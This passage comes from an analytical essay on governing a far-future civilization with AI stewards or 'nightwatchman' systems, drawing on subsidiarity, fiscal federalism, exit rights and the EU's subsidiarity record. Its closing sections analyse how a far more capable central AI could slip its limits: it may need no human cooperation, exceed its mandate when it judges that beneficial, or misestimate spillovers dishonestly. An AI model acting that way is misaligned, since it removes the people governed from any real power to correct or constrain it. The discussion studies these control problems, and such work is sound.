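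Tang's design has no permanent top level. A larger system might bring stewards together for a particular problem, but it wouldn't rule them. The dispute over the tannery in the three-town example could therefore go unresolved, because the river's steward and the air's steward could each refuse to give way. Nobody would have standing authority over the widest harms either. Tang proposes developing technology that makes defence easier than attack, so that someone who breaks the rules can't do much damage. If attack stays easier, an AI that ignored its limits would have an advantage over the stewards that respected theirs.

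Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, wants a democratic federation at the top level to contain any culture that tries to take over the rest. He fears that some takeovers would happen through ideas spread by highly persuasive AI. Preventing these takeovers would give the federation far more to do than a nightwatchman state, since ideas cross borders. A section by Aaron Aggarwal adds that filters meant to protect a community from outside persuasion can also trap its members and silence dissent.

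### A one-in-a-million chance

The nightwatchman and Krier's state leave most decisions to others because relatively few activities can do vast harm. That may not stay true.

Suppose a village wants to grow a modified microbe that is worth 100 to it. There is a one-in-a-million chance that the microbe escapes and causes a loss of 10 billion outside the village. The expected spillover is 10,000, a hundred times what the village gains, so the decision moves to the top even though this village will almost certainly never harm anyone. If a million villages each take the same risk independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

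1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent.

Forethought makes a similar argument about billions of galaxies, each with millions of settled star systems. It argues that with so many systems, some failure is "a statistical inevitability", however rarely any one of them goes wrong.

A charge of 10,000 would stop the village as surely as a ban, so the decision would be the village's in name only. The charge also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the real chance of disaster were one in a billion, the right charge would be 10 and the village should go ahead. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the right figure is one in a billion and a 40 percent chance that it is one in a million. The expected harm is still about 4,000. If local choice prevails unless the higher figure is more likely than not, the village would proceed, at an expected net loss of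 about 3,900. In the earlier example with uncertain spillovers, the same presumption led to a loss of about half a unit. Subsidiarity is therefore a poor guide to harms of this kind, unless its burden of proof gets lighter as the possible loss grows.

The 63 percent figure also depends on the villages' risks being independent. If the microbe always escaped and the only doubt was whether it was deadly, the risks would not be independent, because a deadly microbe would be deadly wherever anyone grew it. The table assumes that the disaster can happen only once.

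| A million villages grow the microbe | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Total gain to the villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs its own one-in-a-million risk | 63% | 6.3 billion | 100 million |
| All share a single one-in-a-million risk | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 100 million |

In the second case, a million villages together should grow the microbe even though one village alone shouldn't, because the others add nothing to the risk the first has already taken. The decision still belongs at the top, since it is a single decision for everyone, but the right answer is to allow the microbe. An AI that checked each village's application separately would refuse all of them.

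Forethought accepts that its argument from numbers doesn't fully cover vacuum decay, because physics may rule it out everywhere. It cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately. The argument is stronger for reckless expansion, where each system's chance of going wrong is fairly independent of the others'.

If powerful technology gives many activities the microbe's small chance of a huge loss, the rule centralizes nearly everything. An activity worth 100 with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster moves to the central level once the possible loss exceeds 100 million. Better tools for editing genes or writing software would push more of a village's ordinary work past that point, until the village controlled its lamps and choir but not its clinic or workshops.

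Better defences would reduce the expected spillover. If doctors could produce a vaccine within days and so cut the possible loss to 10 million, the expected spillover would fall to 10 and the decision could return to the village. The strongest argument for Tang's approach is that it makes local choice safer instead of taking it away.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are sceptical of forecasts in which small errors lead to permanent catastrophe. They argue that such forecasts underestimate the institutions that have helped liberal societies avoid similar predicted crises, and they defend democratically governed markets even for the far future. The 63 percent figure leaves out this kind of correction because it assumes the villages carry on whatever happens. If they grow the microbe one after another, near misses are ten times as common as disasters, and everyone stops after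 the first near miss, the chance of a disaster falls to about 9 percent. This is a strong reason not to centralize too early for harms that give some warning, but it is much less reassuring about vacuum decay, which might give none.

### Moving up only the dangerous part

If a village can't be trusted with modified microbes, the AI could take over the rules for those and leave decisions about the school, the clinic, the brewery and everything else with whoever makes them now. Forethought and Krier both intend something like this.

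An AI with the power to forbid only the widest harms can still need very broad powers of surveillance. To stop anyone from growing a dangerous microbe, it first has to find the microbe, and a laboratory may look like a brewery from outside. Suppose one workshop in a million is dangerous, and a remote check wrongly flags one harmless workshop in a thousand. For every dangerous workshop, the check will flag about 1,000 harmless ones, and the AI will have to look inside them all.

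Forethought accepts much of this. Its nightwatchman would monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligent AIs, and it or a trusted delegate would probably have to audit how people used computing power. It might have to watch every large industrial facility in the star system. Forethought compares this to the "freedom tags" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined for monitoring individuals, but hopes that nightwatchmen will need to watch only large-scale industry.

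Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how small the equipment for doing vast harm can be. A probe that travels near the speed of light probably needs a huge launch site, which would be easy to see. Making a pathogen might require only a bench and a refrigerator. Forethought says the details depend on what mature technology makes possible, so designers who set the limits of surveillance now would partly be guessing.

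An AI could inspect a brewery without deciding what it brews. Forethought points to work on *structured transparency*, which aims to let an inspector learn the answer to one precise question and nothing else. An AI might report only whether a building contained a forbidden microbe, and keep no record of who was there or what they said. Surveillance could also be stricter for some harms than for others. Forethought says that if loose surveillance lets a few people avoid their galactic taxes, "that is not the end of the universe", whereas the checks against vacuum decay would have to be extremely robust.

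Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with this much surveillance, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably stay within a precise remit. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

Even a perfect nightwatchman would make the future worse for some people. Forethought concedes that the scheme is incompatible with some ideas of freedom, self-determination and privacy. For example, a religious order that wanted no machines in its houses might have to accept sensors. Because the nightwatchman must be able to defeat anyone in the colony, Pettit's objection to domination applies to it too.

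### Fixing the code and copying the watchman

Forethought's other main worry is *lock-in*, meaning that a choice becomes practically impossible to reverse. A code that is too broad and too hard to change could end moral progress, but rogue colonists will find ways around a code that is too narrow, or rewrite one that is too easy to change. Forethought would delay the final version until people had reflected carefully, and would let legitimate authorities update it, which requires deciding which authorities are legitimate.

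Forethought's earlier essay *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* advises making major new institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless someone renews them. Its model is Intelsat, the American-led project for a global satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Other countries were more willing to join because those agreements were temporary.

A nightwatchman could hardly work this way. If its mandate lapsed while the colonies argued about renewal, every forbidden activity could start again, and anyone who wanted to break the code would only have to block the vote. Forethought suggests instead that the nightwatchmen switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. This fits fiscal federalism, since there would be no more spillovers between galaxies to control.

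People could also learn more before they wrote the code. A reader commenting on *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and checking what goes wrong at each step before anyone leaves the solar system. People would then discover mistakes while still close enough together to fix them.

Copying the nightwatchman also copies any flaw in it to every star system. Forethought considers using many different designs, but notes that each extra design adds another chance that one fails and lets a system go rogue. Suppose any design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If every system uses the same design, there is a 1 percent chance that all the nightwatchmen are flawed. If a hundred independent designs are each used in a hundredth of the systems, it is practically impossible that all are flawed, but there is a 63 percent chance that at least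 one is. Variety is therefore safer when a failure harms only the system where it occurs, such as when a nightwatchman starts controlling its own colonists, but a single design is safer against vacuum decay, since one failure anywhere would be enough to allow it.

Two independently designed nightwatchmen in every system would ease this conflict. If either could enforce the code alone, anyone could break it only if both failed, and the chance of that is one in 10,000. But the colonists would face about twice the risk of a nightwatchman exceeding its powers.

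Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilizations and the whole future, to be far below one. A billion galaxies with a million settled systems each would contain 10¹⁵ systems. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, each system's chance of failure over its whole history would have to be one in 10¹⁷. Forethought admits that nobody can build anything so reliable today, and hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually make it possible. In a world of a thousand communities, each with its own nightwatchman, each nightwatchman's chance of failure could be as high as one in 100,000 and still meet the same target.

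## Harm inside a community and the right to leave

A perfect nightwatchman would keep one star system from harming another. It would do much less for someone whose own neighbours mistreat her.

### Harm that never crosses a border

Suppose a village of 100 bans a religion that only one resident, Miriam, still practises. She loses her job, and her neighbours stop speaking to her. Everyone the ban affects lives in the village, so the decision is already made by the smallest unit that contains its effects, and moving it up to the province wouldn't internalize any spillovers.

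Oates's theorem assumes that each community chooses what is efficient for its own residents, so it doesn't justify the ban. If the other 99 each value the ban at 1 and Miriam loses 150, the village is worse off by 51 in total. But the rule for assigning decisions depends on where the effects fall, not on how well the village decides, so the village stays in charge. If Miriam lost only 60, the ban would raise the village's welfare, as measured in the earlier examples, by 39.

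The village school teaches Miriam's nine-year-old son, Tom, that the world beyond the valley burned down long ago. The village has also built a digital mind to run its mill. The work distresses this mind, but the village designed it to want nothing else. Neither case has any effect outside the valley.

All three cases are far too small to fall under Forethought's ban on astronomical suffering, but that ban is the only part of the nightwatchman's code that could protect people from their own community. Forethought lists such suffering among the "huge negative externalities" a rogue system could impose on others. Most of the victims would live in the system that hurt them, however, so the ban is in effect a rule about what a community may do to its own members. Forethought plans to switch the nightwatchmen off once galaxies can no longer affect one another, but concedes that the risk of suffering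 would remain, since a community could still harm its own members.

Extending the spillover rule to count outsiders' distress would make Miriam's protection depend on whether outsiders heard about her treatment and whether they objected to it. If 1,000 people elsewhere each mind her treatment by 0.1, the village causes a spillover of 100. If nobody hears about her, the spillover is zero, and if those 1,000 people dislike her religion, they may be glad of the ban. The same accounting would also count the Baptist's objection to a liquor shop three counties away.

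The problem would be much larger if today's states divided space among themselves, because an autocrat could end up ruling permanently over far more people than have ever lived. An agreement that protected his borders would also keep anyone from rescuing his subjects. Even if he treated them well, their lives would depend on his continuing to do so. But leaving autocrats out of the bargain is also dangerous, because a state that expected no share might race to seize one. A right to leave looks like a good compromise, since the ruler would keep his territory but couldn't hold his subjects there against their will.

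### Voting with one's feet

Tiebout's 1956 model, in which people move to the town whose package of services and taxes they like best, is the standard economic account of how leaving can work. Moving, or staying put, reveals what they want in the way that buying or not buying does in a shop. The model has seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely, and their preferences are fixed.
2. They know what every community offers and charges, and respond to the differences.
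3. There are many communities to choose from.
4. Nobody has to live near a job, because everyone lives on dividends.
5. No community's services affect another community.
6. For each package there is a population at which the cost per resident is lowest, because something, such as the beach, is in limited supply.
7. Communities below that population try to attract residents, and those above it try to lose some.

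Tiebout wrote about moving costs in relation to services such as golf courses and schools, but his discussion also applies to persecution. If lifeguards win higher wages, he says, a resident who doesn't care about beaches must decide whether the tax saving elsewhere is worth the cost of moving. Similarly, if leaving would cost Miriam 40, the village can treat her almost 40 worse than her best alternative would, and she will still stay.

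Nozick, whose term the nightwatchman is named after, bases a whole political order on the right to leave. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines that anyone can create a world and its inhabitants, who can then stay or leave to create worlds of their own. A world is stable if everybody chooses to stay. A world with an exploiting monarch wouldn't be stable, because his subjects could move to an identical world without him. Nozick calls a world that people may leave an *association*, and one that forbids some of them to leave an *east-berlin*.

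On Earth, the nearest equivalent is a minimal state containing many voluntary communities, which needn't be liberal themselves. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2023) gives the examples of a commune without private property and a community that makes one form of worship central to public life. Nozick adds that people who move to a privately founded town have no right to a say in running it unless the owner grants one. Leaving therefore has to serve much of the purpose that voting serves elsewhere.

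The blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar order in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands, and groups of like-minded people settle them under charters of their own, which may even provide for an absolute monarch. A central body called UniGov keeps several tasks:

- It runs a joint army that stops islands from invading one another.
- It stops pollution that harms other islands.
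- It keeps out broadcasts and goods that an island doesn't want.
- It flies anyone who wants to leave to another island, free of charge, and punishes any island that tries to stop them.
- It sets strict laws on raising children and teaches every child about the other islands.
- It taxes people who use an expensive island's schools and then move somewhere cheaper.

UniGov's tasks concerning war, pollution and broadcasts address spillovers between islands. UniGov also intervenes inside the islands when it guarantees that people can leave and teaches the children, and Alexander considers protecting children its most important task.

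He doubts that exit would do as much in practice. Americans can move to any of fifty states, with different taxes and gun laws, by renting a room there, but few move for political reasons because they have homes, friends and jobs where they are. The research is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues cite one study in which people moved into areas where toxic pollution had fallen, and another in which communities became more alike over time, although people choosing places that suit their tastes should have made them more different.

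### What leaving requires

To leave, Miriam needs to know about other places, have somewhere to go and be able to get there. Nozick admits that in the real world information and travel take time and money, and that some communities may keep their members ignorant. A central AI could solve most of these problems by describing other communities to her privately and accurately, arranging a visit and paying her fare. It could also pay her an income wherever she lived, which would make Tiebout's assumption that people live on dividends much more realistic than it was in 1956.

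Finding somewhere to go is harder. In Nozick's model, no association admits a person who takes more from it than she gives. If Miriam contributes 10 a year and needs care costing 30, no association will compete for her. Alexander's answer is a capital that must accept everyone. An AI could build such a place quickly, but Miriam would still have to leave her sister behind. She might also want to live among people who share her religion, and there may not be enough of them to form a community.

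She would also have to leave without Tom unless somebody decided he could go with her. If the central AI settles custody, it is ruling on family life inside the village, but if the village settles it, it can keep her there by not letting him leave.

Being free to leave also requires a mind that the community hasn't shaped to stay. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that moving must be free and uncoerced before people's staying can show that they think their community is the best available. The test also requires fixed preferences, because otherwise the standard for "best" shifts. Suppose Miriam has money, information and an invitation from the next valley, but stays because her village taught her as a girl that people who leave are damned. The AI can tell her that it sees no evidence for this. If she still believes it and the AI removes her anyway, it is acting on an idealized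 value, which is what she would want if she had been raised differently. So an AI can supply information, transport and a place to live without overruling her, but giving her a different mind would overrule her.

### Children

In Tiebout's model, children appear only as a reason for their parents to choose a town with good schools. They don't choose anything themselves.

Tom can't use a right to leave if he thinks there is nowhere to go. Even if he knew there were other places to live, few people would let a nine-year-old emigrate because he was angry about bedtime. If he has to wait until he is eighteen, he gets the right after most of his schooling is over.

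Nozick writes that children must be "informed of the range of alternatives in the world" but does not say how. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a libertarian blog post, opposes a general education law because a state could use it to impose its own answers to contested questions. It proposes instead that badly educated children be able to sue their parents or the community's leaders once they grow up. It also argues that such neglect would be rare, since a community that taught its children nothing useful would have nothing to trade for medicine or food.

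That economic pressure would mostly disappear if an AI provided medicine and food to everyone. The lawsuit has a different weakness, because Tom would first have to realize that his education had failed him. If he still believes the outside world burned down, he won't look for a court there. Damages might deter some parents, but they would come too late to change Tom's own childhood.

Alexander's compulsory class would reach Tom sooner. Its teachers are supposed to give every child a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", so somebody has to decide what that view includes. Agreeing that Tom should learn that other countries exist is easier than agreeing on what he should learn about damnation. If the central AI taught this class to every child, it would help form the preferences it was later supposed to respect. Limiting the class to a short list of checkable facts, including how to leave,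 would limit that influence, but it might do little to counter nine years of sermons.

### Beings made to want their place

The mind in the mill is free to leave but never will. Nozick saw this problem in his own model. The creator of a world could imagine inhabitants who most want to live in that world, even as "abject slaves". No other world could attract them, so competition would not improve their treatment.

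Nozick stipulates that a creator may not guarantee that a world's inhabitants will want to stay. A creator may not describe a world from which it logically follows that its inhabitants most want to live there, or one from which he knows that this follows causally. Nozick limits the causal rule to what the creator knows because a creator can't exploit a consequence he isn't aware of. This is reasonable for human designers, who can't predict much. But a highly capable AI might know what nearly every design would lead a mind to want, so the same rule would forbid it to make almost any mind that was content where it was.

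Bader suggests generating the populations at random, so that nobody can rig them. That would fix the thought experiment, but in practice someone still has to choose the range of minds to draw from. If every mind in that range likes milling, drawing at random doesn't help. A real rule would have to ban certain designs, perhaps those that combine distress at a task with an inability to want anything else. Somebody outside the village would then have to inspect the minds it made.

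The right to leave also protects only beings that can choose. Nozick gives it to "rational" creatures, meaning those with the full rights of human beings. It wouldn't protect an infant, or a created mind that could suffer but couldn't plan.

An autocrat could get around the compromise by creating beings to rule. His subjects' right to leave gives him a reason to treat them decently, but only while he needs them. In the experiment with thirty language-model agents, leaving was a weak threat because centres could find replacements. A ruler who could create contented subjects would always have replacements. He could let every dissenter leave, fill a galaxy with beings who adored him, and truthfully say that none of his subjects wanted to leave.

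### When taxpayers can leave too

A right to leave also makes it harder for a community to look after its poor. Suppose a town taxes ten rich residents 4 each and gives ten poor residents 4 each. If three of the rich move away and three poor people arrive, the same tax raises 28 for thirteen poor residents, or about 2.15 each. To keep paying them 4 each, the town would have to tax each remaining rich resident about 7.43, which would probably drive out more of the rich.

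There is still a case for local redistribution. Agrawal and colleagues report Mark Pauly's argument that people may care mostly about the poor who live near them, and that some places are more generous than others. They also describe how the central government can match what each state spends on the poor, to offset the fear of attracting more of them. The United States had such matching grants until the welfare reform of the 1990s replaced them with fixed sums.

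Businesses can leave a community, just as people can. Brueckner (2004), in *Fiscal Decentralization with Distortionary Taxation*, simulates communities that want different amounts of public services and fund them by taxing mobile capital. Each chooses its own level of services, but fear of losing capital generally holds spending down. In one case, where demand for services was low and tastes differed greatly, local choice raised average welfare by 4.28 percent, about three-quarters of the gain it would have produced without tax competition. In another, where capital moved away easily, local choice lowered welfare by more than 17 percent, even though tastes were just as varied for that level of demand.

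Brueckner also tried a minimum tax rate. Two communities that had chosen rates of 19.94 and 6.26 both became slightly better off when neither could go below 7, and they could still set different rates.

The main reply is that rulers ought to worry about losing people. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) sets out the argument that competition drives out wasteful or self-serving local governments just as it drives out badly run firms. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that even a minority of well-informed movers can create pressure that benefits everybody.

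Agrawal and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from local taxes. Taxes fell as the number of municipalities rose in places where elected officials had more control over taxes and citizens voted on them directly less often. Competition between municipalities may have restrained officials who would otherwise have taxed too much. But those officials still faced elections, so the finding is weak evidence about autocrats, and low taxes didn't necessarily help anyone in Miriam's position.

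The benefit to everyone also depends on rulers treating people who would leave the same as people who would stay. Suppose a ruler can take 1 from each of 100 villagers, but ten of them would leave if he did, and each departure would cost him 12. If he has to treat everyone the same, he gains 90 from those who stay and loses 120 from the departures, so he takes nothing from anyone. If he can identify the ten and spare them, he takes 90 from the others and loses nothing. A ruler with a capable AI adviser could probably identify them. The villagers who can't leave would then need a rule requiring him to treat everyone equally, which further limits what he may do inside the community.

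### A central minimum with local additions

Some redistribution can be justified within the economists' framework. *Tobin Meets Oates* (Calsamiglia, Garcia-Milà and McGuire, 2010) starts from the economist James Tobin's idea that people want goods that shape a person's chances in life, such as schooling and health care, to be shared more equally than income. The paper calls this concern *solidarity* and models it as a dislike of differences between regions in how much of these goods they provide. In this model, a poor region that spends more on its schools benefits everyone who cares about the gap, so its decision has a spillover even if no pupil crosses the border.

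In the simulations, two rich regions have wealth of 80 each and two poor ones have 20 each. The strength of solidarity is the percentage of well-being that people would lose from the level of inequality that would arise if nobody cared about inequality. Each system's loss is the share of resources that could be saved while keeping everyone as well off as they are under that system.

| Strength of solidarity | One central level for all | Regions decide alone | Regions may also give to one another | Central minimum, local additions |
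|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 21.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 12.9% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 7.0% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 27.1% | 14.2% | 1.1% |

The central minimum does best whenever people care at all about the gap between rich and poor regions. It raises provision in the poor regions and lets the rich ones add more. Voluntary gifts do badly when there is more than one rich region, because each would rather let another pay. The gifts work well with one region of each type but stop altogether with three of each.

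Matching grants do no better here than leaving the regions alone, although they worked well for ordinary spillovers. A single matching rate pays the most to rich regions, because they spend the most. Extra spending in a rich region widens the gap, so the ideal payment would be positive for poor regions and negative for rich ones.

The comparison somewhat favours the central minimum because it assumes the centre picks the best possible one. Calsamiglia and colleagues mention a model by Jacques Crémer and Thomas Palfrey in which voters choose minimums that are too high. The simulations also leave out migration.

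More seriously for Tom, the model measures how much each region provides but not who receives it. A village could spend the full minimum on a school that admitted only boys, or one that taught its pupils that the outside world had burned down. To protect Tom, the minimum would have to be guaranteed to each child and cover what the school taught.

### Repairing the rule or adding another

If the reason for the minimum is that outsiders care, Oates's framework needs no change, and solidarity is one more spillover to weigh. This is a reasonable way to justify a national minimum for schools but a poor way to protect the mind in the mill. In the top row of the table, where solidarity is zero, the regions lose nothing by deciding alone. So if nobody outside the valley cared about created minds, the village could go on distressing this one.

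A floor of rights would protect it regardless of what outsiders felt. The floor is therefore a separate principle that takes priority over the rule about spillovers. That rule could still divide most decisions above the floor, such as street lighting, drains and what a village teaches beyond the minimum.

How much communities can still decide for themselves depends on how high the central minimum is set. In the simulations, if the centre keeps raising it, the regions eventually add nothing and the system turns into central provision. Broad rights can have the same effect. A ban on torture would leave most villages as they are, but a right to flourish, enforced by an AI with its own estimate of what flourishing is, would let the AI object to a village's school, its church and perhaps its voluntary groups.

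One way to keep the floor low is to set it according to how able each person is to leave. For a competent adult, the floor could be mainly physical safety and a real chance to leave, including a place that has to take her in. Miriam's village could then remain as strict as its members liked. Children and created minds would need more protection because they can't rely on leaving. Outside control would therefore be greatest over how a community raises its children, which is probably where many communities would resent it most.

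## Who rules on spillovers, and what holds the AI to its limits

Communities would keep every decision without large spillovers, provided they respect a minimal set of rights. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a spillover, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

### One ban at four levels

Suppose a town bans a religion that 300 of its residents practise. The town hurts nobody physically and lets anyone leave, so the ban doesn't breach the floor. Two hundred believers move to the next town, which has to house them. Shops across the valley lose trade from visitors who used to come for the religion's yearly festival. People all over the country are upset.

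| Effects that count as spillovers | Where the affected outsiders live | Smallest unit that contains the effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | The hill town |
| The cost of housing refugees | The next town | The two towns together |
| Refugees and lost trade | The valley | A valley district |
| Refugees, lost trade and distress | The whole country | The central AI |

The choice between these rows depends on a prior rule about which effects are harms that outsiders may complain of, so more evidence about the ban wouldn't help.

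Economists usually don't count losses that reach people only through the market as spillovers. A shopkeeper has no right to her customers, and the money they stop spending in the valley probably goes to shops elsewhere. The cost of housing refugees looks like a clearer case of a spillover, but the hill town could reply that its neighbour chose to let them in. If the designers accept that reply, a town that drives people out causes a spillover only when its neighbours choose to take them in. The refugees lose the most. They are outsiders once they have left, but they had a vote when the town adopted the ban, so their losses don't fit the usual definition of a spillover either.

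If distress counted as a spillover, objections like the Baptist's to a distant liquor shop would count too, and almost any decision could move to a higher level. But if distress never counts, outsiders have no standing to object to the ban, however cruel it is. Designers could try counting only distress at a wrong, but then someone has to decide whether the ban is wrong, and the hill town and its critics disagree about that.

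An AI that acts on idealized values could stretch the category of spillovers further. Suppose outsiders don't mind the ban, but the AI predicts that they would be appalled if they understood the religion better. If it counts how they would feel, it can find a spillover in nearly every local decision, and the actual-preference domains will shrink to nothing without anyone abolishing them. To prevent this, the designers could have the AI predict a decision's effects on outsiders using its own knowledge, but judge whether those effects are harmful by the outsiders' present values. The AI could then count an undetected poison in the river as a spillover, because people already object to being poisoned, but it couldn't count offence that outsiders don't feel.

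Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015), in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle*, point out that people have to settle who decides such questions, and on what grounds, before they can apply subsidiarity. The Catholic Church has a hierarchy that settles this for its members. Elsewhere, whoever rules on spillovers controls the size of every domain. If the central AI makes those rulings, it could follow its rule about spillovers perfectly and still decide almost anything.

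### The European Union's record

The European Union is an example of a centre judging its own restraint. The European Commission drafts the Union's laws and also makes the first assessment of whether they are needed at Union level. These assessments consider, among other things, "negative externalities", or harmful spillovers, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity* (2026).

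Since 2009, national parliaments have been able to object under Protocol No 2, an annex to the Union's treaties:

1. The Commission sends them each draft law. A parliament, or one chamber of it, then has eight weeks to send a *reasoned opinion* explaining why the draft breaches subsidiarity.
2. Each country has two votes, which its two chambers share if it has two. With 27 member states, that makes 54 votes.
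3. Objections worth a third of the votes, now 18, make a *yellow card*. For police cooperation and criminal justice, a quarter is enough. The Commission must then review the draft, but it may keep, change or withdraw it as long as it gives reasons.
4. Objections worth a majority of the votes make an *orange card*, which applies only to the Union's ordinary procedure for passing laws. If the Commission keeps the draft, either 55 percent of the governments in the Council or a majority of votes cast in the European Parliament can stop it on subsidiarity grounds.

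By November 2025 there had been three yellow cards and no orange ones, according to the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025).

| Yellow card | Subject of the draft law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The right to strike in cross-border disputes | The Commission withdrew it |
| 2013 | A European public prosecutor | The Commission kept it, and 20 member states went ahead without the others in 2017 |
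| 2016 | Terms for workers posted to another country | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

Even the 2012 withdrawal is weak evidence that the cards work. Rost recounts that the Commission did not accept the subsidiarity objections and said it was withdrawing the draft because it lacked support in the Council. Rost also reports Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat's criticism that the parliaments had mostly attacked the draft's political merits. If so, the parliaments were invoking a rule about who should decide in order to argue over what to decide. Communities under a central AI would be tempted to do the same.

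Most draft EU laws draw far too few objections from national parliaments to trigger a yellow card. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts 14 reasoned opinions that year, six of them from the Swedish parliament. The draft that met the most opposition, on common rules for calculating large companies' taxable income, drew objections worth six votes. The Commission has promised a joint reply at seven votes, and a yellow card takes 18. National parliaments have asked for ten weeks to object instead of eight, and for a threshold of a quarter of the votes. The extra time might help, but the lower threshold would still be 14 votes, more than twice what any draft drew in 2024.

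The European Parliament sees little evidence that the Commission significantly changes its drafts because of reasoned opinions. The Commission answers that it may be more effective for the Parliament and Council to consider the objections when they amend the drafts. It also says that any formal change to the procedure would require a new treaty, which makes the national parliaments' check hard to improve as well as hard to abolish.

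Judges have not made up for the weakness of the cards. Miettinen and Tervo write that the Court of Justice has never annulled a Union measure on grounds of subsidiarity. The Parliament's resolution mentions two court cases that arose from the warning system, and the judges found no breach in either. In 2024 the French National Assembly became the first national chamber to use its right under the protocol to challenge a law in court, in this case a regulation on asylum and migration. In June 2026 the Court announced that Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta had advised it to dismiss the case, though such advice doesn't bind the judges.

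According to *The Principle of Subsidiarity in European Union Law*, the Court treats subsidiarity as a political value judgement and mainly checks whether the lawmakers gave reasons and avoided obvious mistakes. The Court can accept thin reasons. In an early case described in CVCE's *The exercise of powers*, the lawmakers had stated that the action was on such a scale that the member states couldn't carry it out adequately and the Community could do it best. The judges accepted this, although it does little more than repeat the treaty's own test.

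The Court can be much stricter. In October 2024 it annulled a rule that made lorries return to their home country every eight weeks. Lawmakers had added the rule during negotiations and couldn't produce the basic facts they had relied on, so the Court found a breach of *proportionality*, the principle that the Union should do no more than its aims require. It didn't decide whether the rule was a good one. A court that asked for evidence in the same way about subsidiarity might find more breaches.

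A record without annulments could also mean that the Commission behaves well, perhaps because it drops its weakest ideas before drafting them. But the member states have a better protection than the cards or the Court, one that a village under a central AI would lack. The states' governments vote on most Union laws in the Council, where the draft on strikes lacked enough support to pass.

### Why federations keep their limits

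In a 2005 article, the political scientists Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast consider why a central government strong enough to hold a federation together doesn't absorb its members. They argue that the limits have to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that everyone who could break them does better by keeping them. The centre will keep to its limits only if the members can punish it for overstepping and will act together to do so.

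Suppose a federation has ten provinces, and each one's cooperation in collecting taxes and supplying soldiers is worth 10 a year to the centre. The centre would gain 30 a year by taking over one province's courts. If only that province stops cooperating, the centre is still 20 ahead. If four provinces stop, it loses 40 and ends up 10 behind. The other provinces have a reason to join in, since any of them could be next, but each will hesitate unless it expects the others to act too. A constitution helps by setting limits that all the provinces know, so that they recognize the same breach at the same time.

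Jenna Bednar, another political scientist, argues in a 2009 book that no single safeguard is enough. A revolt by the provinces is too drastic a response to small breaches, so a durable federation also needs courts, elections and political parties to deal with those. The threat of revolt backs up these milder checks, and each safeguard makes up for some of the others' weaknesses.

The European Union fits this account. It has no army and depends on national officials to carry out most of its laws. Its members were independent states before they joined, and Britain has left. Members can therefore resist the Union even if its judges never rule for them. Follesdal gives an older example from what is now Uganda. In Ganda society before the fourteenth century, the head of a tribe dissatisfied with the chief could withdraw from the chief's jurisdiction, which gave the chief a reason to serve the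 tribes' interests.

### When the ruler needs nobody

By the same arithmetic, a central AI is harder to restrain the less it needs the communities' cooperation. If taking over a power is worth G to the centre, and each community's cooperation is worth c, the centre loses by it only if more than G/c communities refuse to cooperate. In the example, more than three had to refuse. If machines do most of the work and each community's cooperation is worth only 0.01, more than 3,000 must refuse. If the AI needs no cooperation at all, it loses nothing even if every community agrees that it has overstepped and refuses.

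Designers could try to make the AI depend on people. For example, the communities could hold keys that they must renew each month to keep its data centres running. This would restore some of their leverage, as long as the AI couldn't build other data centres or persuade the keyholders to cooperate. It would also let a large enough group of communities demand favours in exchange for renewing their keys.

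Otherwise the limits depend on how the AI is built and what it values. In emergencies, ancient Rome sometimes gave a dictator full power for at most six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the success of such arrangements to the dictators' limited advantage in capability and to a society that expected them to step down and could punish them if they didn't. None of this would restrain a central AI. In Rost's analysis, an AI that accepts limits must value them, be physically unable to get round them, or not be capable enough to do so. The last contradicts the assumption that the AI is far more capable than people. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the AI could reason its way to accepting correction because it governs better when people trust it. But people's trust would then be useful to the AI, so it would not be entirely independent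 of them.

Rost considers a favourable case, in which the AI tries to do its job. It has a narrow mandate, elected governments below it keep all other powers, and people can override it and must regularly renew its authority. Rost finds it easier to design limits on the AI's scope than a remedy for domination. Independent reviewers could enforce a written mandate, which is a difficult but familiar problem. Domination comes from the gap in capability between the AI and the people it governs, so reforming the institutions around the AI doesn't remove it. Rost thinks it calls for a new theory of what control over such a ruler could mean.

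This optimism about scope is only partly justified. The limits would have to hold even when the AI can show that exceeding them would do good, and Rost concedes that this leads back to the question of whether the AI accepts correction. Even so, people can check some limits without following the AI's reasoning. For example, they can see whether it has left a village's lamps alone. They would find it much harder to tell whether it had estimated a spillover honestly, which is another reason to keep the rule about spillovers simple.

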